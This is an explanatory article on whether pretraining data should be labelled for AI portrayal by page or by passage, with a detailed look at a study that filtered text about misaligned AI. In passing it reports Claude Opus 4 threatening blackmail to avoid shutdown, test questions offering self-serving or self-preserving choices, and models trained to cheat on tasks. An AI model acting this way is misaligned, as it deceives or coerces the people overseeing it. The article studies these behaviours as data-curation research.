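# Passage-level and document-level labelling of AI content in long web documents

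## Why one label may not fit a long page

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it learns from, called the training corpus, often contains trillions of tokens and comes mostly from the web. The first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. According to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), developers have historically built pretraining corpora almost entirely from HTML pages in snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive.

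A corpus stores its text in units called documents, which can be of any length. On the web a document is usually one page, but a page can be a short news item, a transcript of a three-hour interview or a forum thread with hundreds of posts. Many corpora also include whole books. The longest document in two well-known corpora, The Pile and RedPajama, is an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences. It has more than 28 million tokens, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

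Developers label documents for many properties, such as language, quality and toxicity. A portrayal label records whether a text depicts AI and, if so, whether the AI behaves well, badly or neither. Interest in this label rests on the hypothesis that models pick up expectations about how an AI behaves from their training text, and later act on them when a user addresses them as an AI assistant. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed a version of this hypothesis in May 2026. In tests the year before, Claude Opus 4 had threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair after learning that he planned to shut it down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the company said it believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. *Better Bedtime Stories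 for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes the company's further explanation that, in scenarios its safety training had not covered, Claude fell back on "prior expectations from pre-training data about how an AI assistant would behave". Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI.

If the hypothesis holds even partly, a developer has reason to count such text, remove some of it, or add more text that shows AI behaving well. Anthropic has tried the last of these, and Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* the company's claim that training on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles it sets for Claude made the model behave better.

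Whatever the purpose, decisions are usually made about whole documents. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes data selection as judging each document and then keeping or dropping it. Some of these judgements rest on very little of the text. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of bad words, so one word in a comment can exclude the whole page. Xu and colleagues also report that, at pretraining scale, developers often set one weight for a whole domain (a source or a cluster of documents) because weighting every document separately would require too many resources. A domain weight can't single out one document, and a document label has the same limitation with passages.

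### Four questions about one thread

An invented forum thread about buying second-hand cars runs to 20,000 tokens, and a program cuts it into 40 chunks of 500 tokens each. (A passage is any continuous part of a document that gets its own label or score; a chunk is a passage that a mechanical cutting rule produces.) Thirty-eight of the chunks deal with mileage, rust, insurance and dealers' honesty. Two concern AI. In one, a buyer says a dealer's chatbot told him that a car had never been in an accident, although the chatbot had the repair record. In the other, someone defends the chatbot, saying that it repeated what the dealer had typed into the listing and that it told the buyer to get an inspection. The two chunks total 1,000 tokens, or 5% of the thread.

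What label should the thread get? That depends on what the developer wants to know, and there are at least four candidates.

Whether a page mentions AI at all is the easiest question to automate, because a list of words is enough. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public talk about AI, searched English-language newspapers from January 2018 to June 2024 and kept every article with at least one listed term, 530,445 in all. The list included "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot", but also "bot" and "big data", and the study applied no further filter for context because it aimed for broad coverage. That was sensible for its purpose, but it means that an article that mentions a bot in passing in its last paragraph is included just as a long profile of an AI laboratory is.

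The relevant share measures how much of the page concerns AI. It is the number of tokens in passages that carry the label divided by the number of tokens in the document, which here is 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. Even 5% is slightly too high, because it counts a chunk in full when the chatbot first appears halfway through it.

The thread is about cars, so AI is not its main subject. A page with a high relevant share usually has AI as its main subject, but not always. A digest of thirty unrelated news items may give AI more space than any other topic and still have no main subject.

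**How does the page portray AI?** The first chunk shows a chatbot deceiving someone. The second shows the same chatbot behaving reasonably, or at least excuses it. Counting chunks or tokens doesn't settle the label, because each side has one chunk of 500 tokens. A developer who allows one value per page can use the worse portrayal, label the thread "mixed", or label it "neither", which would also fit a page where an AI does nothing notable. Each choice is an aggregation rule, a formula for turning passage scores into a page label, and each discards something that a reader of the thread would have noticed.

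Two other invented documents show when this matters. The first is a 400-token news item about a bank's chatbot that gave customers false advice. The second is a 120,000-token family novel with one 1,500-token scene in which a robot carries a child out of a flooded house.

| | Forum thread | News item | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20,000 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Does AI appear? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
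| Tokens that concern AI | 1,000 (5%) | 400 (100%) | 1,500 (1.25%) |
| Is AI the main subject? | No | Yes | No |
| How does AI behave? | Badly in one passage, defensibly in the other | Badly | Well |

A single label loses almost no information about the news item, but it fits the novel poorly. The novel contains nearly four times as much text about AI as the news item does, all of it favourable, yet labelling by main subject would group it with documents that have nothing to do with AI. Labelling every document in which AI appears, and then dropping those documents, would discard 118,500 tokens about family life along with the passages about a kind robot.

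### Thresholds, precision and recall

A passage classifier usually gives each passage a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the label is to apply. The developer picks a threshold, and passages that score above it are flagged.

Suppose the developer wants every chunk of the car thread that concerns AI and sets a low threshold of 0.3. The classifier flags four chunks: the two about the chatbot, and two that mention a robot car wash and a satnav with a mind of its own. Precision, the share of flagged chunks that are relevant, is two out of four, or 50%. Recall, the share of relevant chunks that are flagged, is two out of two, or 100%. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier flags only the chunk about deception, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. The relevant chunk it now misses is the defence, which makes the thread look wholly negative about AI. The choice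 of threshold can therefore affect how AI appears to be portrayed, as well as precision and recall, if passages of one kind tend to score lower.

The available figures from real training data are about politics, not AI. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used a language model to label whole documents for their stance on policy issues and checked the labels against a reference set. Averaged over the policy areas, precision was 77% and recall 88%. This means that about 23 of every hundred documents the classifier labelled with a stance did not express it, and that the classifier missed about 12 of every hundred that did express one. Precision also varied by issue, from 85% for environmental protection down to 69% for law and order. A classifier for portrayals of AI could well be just as uneven across kinds of AI story, but these figures don't measure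 that.

Such figures assume agreement on what counts as a correct answer, and that agreement breaks down on long pages. If a page classifier flags the car thread, the flag is correct when the question is whether AI appears, but a false alarm when the question is whether AI is the main subject. Precision therefore depends on the question, and it also depends on the unit. If any appearance of AI counts, flagging the thread is one correct decision out of one when measured in pages. When measured in tokens, the developer has flagged 20,000 to catch 1,000, a precision of 5%. Leaving the thread unflagged avoids flagging the other 19,000 tokens but misses all 1,000 that are about AI.

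### How long web pages are

By one count, long web pages are rare, which would make this a minor problem. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports document lengths for seven web corpora, based on a random sample of 100,000 documents from each. In DCLM-Baseline, which belongs to the same family of web text that Tice and colleagues trained on, the median document has 665 tokens and the mean is 1,235. The median is 410 in FineWeb and 253 in C4. The car thread is thirty times as long as the median DCLM document. A typical web page would fill only about one of the thread's chunks, so a page label and a passage label would be nearly the same.

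Pages that long are rare in other counts too. *NExtLong* (2025) sampled 8 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational text, and found that 0.81% had more than 8,192 tokens. *DataSculpt* (2024) reports that the vast majority of web documents have fewer than 4,000 tokens, while more than half of books have more than 64,000.

But even if long pages are rare, there can still be many of them, and each contains more text than a short page. *M+* (2025) counted the long documents in all of SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. It found 1,607,064 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the band that would include the car thread, and 968,714 of these came from Common Crawl. Multiplying the number of documents in each band from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens by the shortest length in that band gives at least 134 billion tokens, more than a fifth of the corpus. Some of that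 text is books, scientific papers and code, so the share for web pages alone may differ.

The gap between counting pages and counting tokens is widest in a corpus built from German university websites. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 337 tokens for the corpus's HTML pages, shorter than in FineWeb. Yet pages of 2,048 tokens or more hold 81% of the HTML tokens, and pages of at least 131,072 tokens, each as long as a novel, hold a quarter. A random sample of pages from this corpus will therefore be mostly short, even though most of the text used to train a model on it comes from long pages.

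University sites are an extreme case, so the last of those figures does not generalize to the web at large. Idahl and colleagues compared their corpus with the German part of FineWeb2, which comes from a general crawl and has 381.5 billion tokens. Only 0.5 billion of them, about 0.1%, are in pages above 131,072 tokens. For ordinary web text, the problem comes much more from threads and transcripts of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens than from pages that long.

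A small share of PDFs on the general web also holds much of the text. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured 7.9 million PDFs and found that 3.02% of the documents with any text held half of all the tokens. Files of three pages or fewer made up 46.2% of the collection but held 6.46% of its text. Foppiano recommends reporting corpus statistics in both documents and tokens.

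Counting tokens is good advice, but the count can still be wrong if it relies on page labels. Idahl and colleagues measure the academic or educational text in their corpus by adding up the full length of every document with that label, and they acknowledge that individual passages may not fit it. Counting AI text this way would add 20,000 tokens to the total if the car thread is labelled yes and none if it is labelled no, when the correct number is 1,000. The effect on a whole corpus's total depends on how many long pages mention AI only in a fragment, and we can't tell that from document lengths alone.

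## Whole-page labels in the first controlled study of AI portrayal

Tice and colleagues call their paper the first controlled study of whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. To find that text among 550 billion tokens, they used a program that either flagged or passed each document, and they removed every flagged document in full. Most research on filtering deals with other subjects, but this study concerns AI portrayal, so it matters which documents the program flagged.

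### How the filter flags a page

The filter searches the full text of each document for 685 terms, ignoring capitalization. A single term from any of four categories is enough to flag a document. For the other five categories, the document must contain both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from one of four lists of negative terms, such as "dangerous", but the two can be thousands of words apart.

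| Category | Number of terms | Examples | What flags the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | The term alone |
| Hostile AIs in fiction | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | The term alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | The term alone |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | The term alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | The term plus any negative term below |
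| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | The term plus an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | The term plus an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | The term plus an entity |
| Terms for existential risk | 33 | existential risk, extinction | The term plus an entity |

The 128 entities and 336 negative terms form about 43,000 possible pairs, and many harmless pages contain at least one. A football report that mentions a robot mascot and three goals would match, because "goals" is on the list of negative nouns. Some of the terms that can flag a page on their own are also ambiguous. "Transformer" can mean the type of neural network behind most language models or a piece of electrical equipment, so the listed term would also flag a page about substations.

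The filter could remove the car thread even without the two chunks about the chatbot. Another chunk mentions a robot car wash, so if a post anywhere else in the thread calls worn brakes dangerous, the thread contains a matching pair of terms and the filter removes all 20,000 tokens. It would almost certainly remove the family novel too, since a longer text has more chances to contain a pair, and few novels of 120,000 tokens contain none of the 336 negative terms. The robot in the novel rescues a child, but the filter has no label for good behaviour.

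Tice and colleagues wrote the list by hand, starting from terms that tend to appear in writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. To check the list, they labelled 529 documents. Most came from web pages containing science-fiction terms, the forum LessWrong, where people often discuss AI safety, and a collection of AI safety literature. They put 230 in a group covering both discussions of misaligned AI and broader stories of non-human intelligences in conflict with people. The list had to flag all 230 (100% recall) while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

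The team designed the list to catch those particular documents, so the 100% figure doesn't show how many similar pages it missed in the rest of the corpus. A story about a scheming computer that uses none of the listed words would pass the filter. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, just under the ceiling the team had set, and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected and often longer documents. These percentages measure how much text the list catches, not how much web text is about AI.

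Many of the documents that the filter flagged probably did not portray AI in the ordinary sense. The most common reason for a flag was an entity paired with a negative term, but the most common individual keywords were technical phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The flagged documents came mainly from science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government topics. One example in the paper is a podcast transcript consisting largely of an advertisement for a networking course. Tice and colleagues knowingly accepted lower precision to get higher recall, but their description of the filter gives no figure for precision. They say the method is likely unsuitable for production training and suggest several filtering stages or a trained classifier for future work.

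To keep the corpus the same size, the team replaced the removed pages with pages drawn at random from those that remained. Of the 500 billion tokens in the filtered pretraining corpus, 453.5 billion were unique and the rest were repeats. The 46.5 billion repeated tokens are exactly 9.30% of the total, so the stated 9.30% removed is a share of tokens. The midtraining figures don't match as well, since 46.6 billion unique tokens out of 50 billion imply that the filter removed 6.8% rather than the stated 7.88%.

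### The models and their scores

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, making them orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. They used the unfiltered corpus for one model and the filtered version for another. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents, written by language models, to the unfiltered corpus. One model's synthetic documents described AIs that behave well under pressure, and the other's described AIs that misbehave.

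The test consists of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned answer would always gain the AI something useful, such as resources or survival. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents retell scenarios from the article questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. None retell scenarios from the textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect carries over to situations the documents did not describe.

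The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. "Before" and "after" refer to post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
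| Flagged pages removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and by 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good examples lowered it far more, and by almost as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions. Adding bad examples raised it by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions.

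Post-training then narrowed the differences. Every model was trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the filtered model was only about four points better than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions. The advantage from adding good examples also shrank, but it was still 22 points on the article questions.

One result fits the hypothesis poorly. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered and filtered models did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. Timing seems to matter, because when they added such documents only during midtraining, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 67% before post-training and was still 45% afterwards, ten percentage points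 above the unfiltered model's.

Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with adding good examples. With the examples added, filtering lowered the rate on the article questions from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the filtered version did slightly worse, at 16% against 13% without filtering. They conclude that the small gain doesn't justify the effort of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text. That is reasonable for a developer who wants better behaviour from a model, but it leaves open how much a more precise filter could achieve.

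### What else went out with the AI text

Filtering removed stories and essays in which AI behaves badly, but also neutral text about machine learning, favourable text about AI, and everything else on the flagged pages. Repeated pages replaced the removed text in the filtered model's training data. The fall from 45% to 31% is the combined effect of these changes, so we can't attribute it to removing the AI passages alone, let alone to removing those that portray AI badly.

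These models were pretrained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so training would split the car thread into about ten pieces. The two chunks about the chatbot would fall in at most four of them. The other pieces would contain text about rust and insurance and nothing about the chatbot, but filtering by page label removes them too.

Nobody has reported how much of the removed text was about AI. If 5% of every flagged page was about AI, as in the car thread, then about 2.3 billion of the 46.5 billion tokens removed from pretraining were about AI. If every page was like the short news item about the bank's chatbot, all 46.5 billion were. The models with added documents received about 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining. Tice and colleagues find that adding good text works much better than removing text, but the amount of AI text removed could be about half the amount added or nine times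 as much.

AI text is still the most likely cause of most of the effect. The questions are about how an AI acts, so losing posts about rust probably wouldn't change the answers. The filtering also did little general damage, as the filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability tests and the unfiltered one averaged 49%. After post-training, the unfiltered model's misaligned choices on the article questions rose from 35% to 41% when the instructions said it was an AI assistant, while the filtered model's stayed at 31%. We would expect this if the unfiltered model had learned from its training text to associate AI with bad behaviour. But the instruction also had no effect on the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI from the start of pretraining, so this evidence is weak.

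On a personality test given before post-training, however, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think that it knew too little about how an AI system should behave and that its answers were closer to random. A filter that removes nearly all mentions of AI may therefore leave a model ignorant about AI when its developers wanted it to expect AI to behave well.

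Two training runs that the study does not include would help separate these explanations. In one, developers would remove the same amount of text from pages of similar length and subject that never mention AI. In the other, they would cut only the AI passages and keep the rest of each page.

### Short documents about AI and long stories with some AI

The synthetic documents can't fill this gap, because they are about AI from beginning to end. Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million of them, totalling about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 each, which is close to the length of a typical web page. Training on them shows how concentrated text about AI affects a model, but a novel with a robot in one scene is a different case.

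A side experiment comes closer to that case. Tice and colleagues took 5,219 works of public-domain fiction that had been rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Each was about 169,000 tokens, the length of a novel. They also tried 28,872 shorter stories, of about 12,000 tokens each, about a virtuous character with an invented name, and addressed the model by that name in the test. They added each collection to midtraining on the filtered corpus. Models trained on either collection did much worse on the test than those trained on the short documents.

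Tice and colleagues offer density as one explanation, since stories spend many of their tokens on plot and scenery. If that is right, a long document with a small relevant share teaches a model little about AI per token, and repeating whole novels for the sake of one scene would be wasteful. But the short documents also describe nearly the same high-stakes situations as the test questions, while the stories mostly take place in everyday settings. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the short documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference. Isolating the effect of density would require placing the same AI passage in a short document and in a long one.

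### Whether the effect matters in practice

Some researchers doubt that any of this text has much influence on a finished model. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario about dangerous AI, had been told that publishing such scenarios might cause the behaviour they describe. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, predates the results of Tice and colleagues.

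The post's main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and little like the Terminator. The post also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents that described it as habitually cheating on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group adds that any single text is "a drop in the ocean" among thousands of stories about good and bad AIs.

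The last point holds for a writer deciding whether to publish a story, but it is weaker for a developer, who can add or remove billions of tokens at once. The point about post-training is harder to dismiss. In the study by Tice and colleagues, filtering lost most of its advantage after post-training, and that post-training was light by current standards. It included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which now makes up a large part of training at the leading laboratories.

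OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added that missing stage. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about misbehaving AI, using 230,000 of the synthetic documents, or about 340 million tokens. A third copy received neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. It left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

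The models ranked in the expected order on the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On chat tests covering deception, blackmail and other topics, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored similarly. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on one test the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. The three models' averages did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, such as programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

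OpenAI has no firm explanation but suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, the distinction between good and bad portrayals would matter less than portrayal labels imply. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that the effects of text added earlier in training might last longer. The experiment provides little evidence about filtering, since all three models were trained on the same ordinary pretraining text.

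Later work from Anthropic's research fellows is more encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a model's specification, the text that sets out how it should behave. They then trained the models on good behaviour, a step OpenAI had deliberately left out, and report substantially less misconduct by models acting as agents. The documents may therefore need later training that builds on them, although the two experiments also used different texts.

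Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple two-way choices, that their models are too small for realistic tasks as agents, and that they could not afford to repeat training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The first public draft, from December 2025, shows why that matters. It reported that further training on harmless tasks undid the benefits of post-training in some models. Tice and colleagues wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the finding after repeating the test with far more data.

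The researchers also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect against a known hazard, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area, such as harmful medical tips, starts to misbehave in general. O'Brien, who co-wrote the paper, has since described follow-up work on making a model's good character harder to undo. He calls the results modestly positive and the method not yet ready for production.

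## Cutting long pages into passages

Tice and colleagues suggested that a trained classifier might do better than their word list. A word list can be used on a page of any length, but most classifiers have an input limit. Developers often score whole corpora with encoders, small language models that turn a text into a score instead of continuing it, and many of these accept at most 512 tokens. Longer inputs are possible, but a standard encoder compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the input length, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era*. For a long page, a developer therefore has to choose which parts the classifier reads and where to cut.

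The evidence on these choices comes from quality filters, medical and legal text, and search systems, and none of it concerns AI portrayal. The car thread can at least show which text each method would examine. Suppose the two posts about the chatbot form one continuous 1,000-token passage, with the complaint in tokens 12,001 to 12,500 and the defence in tokens 12,501 to 13,000.

| What the classifier reads | Pieces scored | What happens to the two posts |
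|---|---|---|
| The first 512 tokens | 1 | Missed |
| The middle 512 tokens | 1 | Missed |
| The first 8,192 tokens | 1 | Missed |
| Windows of 512 tokens, end to end | 40 | Read, but spread over three windows |
| Windows of 512 tokens, a new one every 256 | 78 | Read, each post almost whole in one window |
| The same, but only the first 14 windows | 14 | Missed |
| Each forum post separately | One per post | Each read whole, if the post boundaries survive |
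| Each topic separately | Depends on the text | Read together, or absorbed into a longer discussion of dealers |

### Reading only the opening

The simplest method classifies only the beginning of the page and applies that score to the whole page. With a limit of 512 tokens, the classifier processes 2.6% of the car thread. A 1,000-token passage placed at random in the thread would overlap those 512 tokens less than 3% of the time.

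To build a corpus of French medical text at Doctolib, a health-technology company, Huang, Sun and colleagues (*Where Does the Signal Live?*, 2026) ran an NVIDIA subject classifier on the first 512 tokens of each document. They kept the documents for which "health" was the most likely of 26 subjects, which left 18.9 million of the 360 million French documents in FineWeb-2. This filter can discard a page that turns to medicine only after its opening.

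It is less clear how FineWeb-Edu handled long pages. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this corpus consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier scored at 3 or more for educational value, about 1.3 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion. The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) cut longer texts into chunks and averaged the scores. We can't tell from the input limit alone whether Hugging Face did the same when it built FineWeb-Edu or scored only the openings.

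The classifier's training labels have a related weakness. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives a language model "an extract from a web page" and prompts it to evaluate the page, so the label for a whole page may be based on only part of it. This hardly matters for most of FineWeb, because the median page has 410 tokens.

Models that accept longer inputs cut documents off later, but they still miss the end of the longest ones. Huang and colleagues scored the remaining documents for educational quality and medical subfield with encoders that accept 8,192 tokens. That limit would cover 41% of the car thread and stop about 3,800 tokens before the complaint. A third model, with a 512-token limit, measured how densely each document uses medical terms. They gave it only the middle of each document to skip boilerplate at the edges, and didn't split documents into chunks because they wanted to keep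 the computation manageable.

Each choice is reasonable, but together they mean that the quality score and the term score are based on different text in long documents. In any document of more than about 16,900 tokens, the middle 512 tokens lie entirely outside the first 8,192. Yet the team's most successful filter required a document to do well on both scores.

A classifier's output may not show that it missed the important part of a document. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested this with Laya, a small encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They hid short texts, mostly of 20 to 60 tokens, at known positions in 1,800-token documents and asked about features such as a text's sentiment or urgency. When the relevant text lay beyond the input limit, Laya answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, about the same as random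 guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the relevant text was within the limit, so a developer can't catch this failure by discarding low-confidence answers.

The failure can also mislead the people who build the system. *ItColBERT* (2026) describes two rounds of extra training meant to improve an Italian search model's poor result on long documents. The developers then measured the documents and found that every one exceeded the model's 512-token window, so the model had been processing only 20.2% of the collection's tokens.

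### Fixed and overlapping windows

To read the whole page, a program can move a window of fixed length through it and score the text at each stop. The distance between the starts of two neighbouring windows is the stride. If a document has *L* tokens, the window has *W* and the stride is *S*, the number of windows for a document longer than one window is

*n* = 1 + (*L* − *W*) / *S*, with the fraction rounded up to a whole number.

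Windows of 512 tokens with a stride of 256 split the 20,000-token car thread into 78 passages. After the first window, the thread needs (20,000 − 512) / 256 = 76.125 more, which rounds up to 77. The last window contains only 288 tokens because the thread ends there.

If the stride equals the window length, the windows don't overlap, and 40 of them cover the thread. This takes the least compute needed to read every token, but the cuts ignore where posts begin and end. In the car thread, one window contains the first 288 tokens of the complaint. The next contains the remaining 212 and the first 300 tokens of the defence, and a third contains the last 200 tokens of the defence. No window contains either post whole, and the only window entirely about AI mixes an accusation with its rebuttal.

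Khan and T's results suggest how a classifier might handle such a mixture. They joined two texts with opposite labels and checked which one the model's answer matched. In the sentiment test, the original model's answer matched the later text in 68% of pairs, and the answers of two retrained versions did so in 71% and 75%. If a portrayal classifier had the same tendency, it would more often label the mixed window by the defence, and the order of the two posts would affect how the AI seems to behave. However, when 100 to 400 tokens of neutral text separated the two texts, the original model's answers matched neither text more often than the other, so the tendency may not be general.

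Overlapping windows reduce the damage. With a stride of 256, six windows touch the passage. One contains 468 of the complaint's 500 tokens, and another contains 456 of the defence's. Any stretch of text no longer than the overlap, here 256 tokens, lies entirely within at least one window. However, the classifier reads most of the thread twice, and adding up the lengths of flagged windows overstates the amount of text about AI. If the classifier flags all six, their lengths total 3,072 tokens, although they cover only 1,792 tokens of the thread, of which 1,000 are about AI.

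Experiments on overlap have had mixed results, and they measure search, where a system has to find the passage that answers a question. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a test on Indian government regulations, the best setting was 256-token chunks with a 32-token overlap, which found about 90% of the relevant evidence, against 87% without overlap. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) reports that, with 1,024-token chunks, an overlap of 256 tokens lowered the average score from 81.9 to 70.8. An overlap of 512 brought it back to 80.8 but nearly doubled the running time. For labelling, the better reason to use overlap is that it guarantees short passages stay whole.

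Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use overlapping windows in *CORTEX*, a system that selects high-quality Chinese web pages for training. Their encoder reads only the first 14 windows of a page, each 512 tokens long with a stride of 256, and a formula combines the window scores into a page score. Fourteen windows cover 13 × 256 + 512 = 3,840 tokens. That is enough for the average page in their corpus, which has 1,800 tokens and needs seven windows, but is only 19% of the car thread.

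In a later step, CORTEX uses a second model to score each sentence of the pages that passed and drop the weak ones, which shrinks the selected text from 27.2 billion tokens to 24.1 billion. But only 15.1 million of 73.2 million pages get that far, and a page with a weak opening fails before the sentence model reads any of it. That order saves computing, but a developer looking for AI passages in pages about other things would lose many of them at the first step.

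Another way to limit computation is to score only a random sample of chunks from the whole document. Cabrera-Diego (2025), in *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, sorted documents into 18 types, such as contracts and treaties, using chunks of at most 128 tokens. The median F-score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.871 with 20 random chunks per document, 0.891 with 48 and 0.898 with 62.

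Sampling works here because nearly every page of a contract is recognizable as part of a contract, whereas a thread that mentions AI twice has few passages that show it. The car thread splits into 157 chunks of 128 tokens, about eight of them on the chatbot. A random sample of 48 chunks would miss all eight about 5% of the time, and a sample of 20 would miss them about a third of the time. The novel's robot scene takes up about 12 of 938 chunks, so a sample of 48 would miss it entirely about half the time.

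### Cutting where the text divides

A program can instead cut at boundaries that the writer or the website put there, such as paragraphs, forum posts or chapters. Cabrera-Diego's program cut at the HTML tags for paragraphs and list items, then split any piece longer than 128 tokens into passages that overlapped by 16 tokens. In the car thread, cutting by post would separate the complaint from the defence exactly, so each could get its own portrayal label.

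Fixed windows rarely match such units. *NitiBench* (2025), a study of question answering on Thai law, found that a fixed chunk size of 250 left 42.5% of the numbered sections in legal texts uncovered, and a chunk size of 300 left 35.6% uncovered.

The typical problem with natural units is their uneven length. One forum post may contain only "same here", while another is longer than the classifier's input limit. A program therefore usually has to merge very short units with their neighbours and split the longest ones into windows. A short reply may also make no sense without the post it answers.

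When a text has no usable boundaries, a model can estimate where the topic changes. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that estimates how likely each possible boundary is to be the right place for a cut. It processes about 13,000 tokens at once. For longer documents, it uses windows that overlap by about 10% and averages the estimates for any boundary that appears in two windows. The car thread would need two windows. Both chatbot posts would lie in the overlap, so the model would have context on both sides of them.

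A topic model might still not separate the posts. If people have been discussing dishonest dealers for 3,000 tokens when someone complains about a dealer's chatbot, the topic arguably hasn't changed. The model could return the whole discussion as one 4,000-token passage, with the chatbot posts making up a quarter of it. Splitting by topic also requires running a second model over every token before the portrayal classifier starts.

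### How long a passage should be

Even when the relevant text lies within the window, surrounding text can cause the model to miss it. Khan and T measured this by adding unrelated text to the short texts they asked about, with an input limit high enough that nothing was cut off. The table gives the share of correct answers for the original Laya and for a version they also trained on long documents.

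| Model and added text | None added | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, office notices | 79% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Original, texts from the other tests | 79% | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on long documents, office notices | 94% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Trained on long documents, texts from the other tests | 94% | 61% | 48% | 44% |

Most of the harm came from the first 100 to 300 tokens of added text, so a 512-token window is already long enough to dilute a brief mention. Training on long documents helped when the added text was bland, but not when it resembled the relevant text. A complaint about a chatbot surrounded by complaints about dealers looks more like the case where the texts were similar.

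The position of the relevant text also affected accuracy. In an 1,800-token document, which the original model could read in full, it answered 60.5% of questions correctly when the relevant text came first and 38.4% when 100 tokens of office notices came before it. This gives some support to cutting at the start of a post rather than by token count, which might start the passage 100 tokens earlier.

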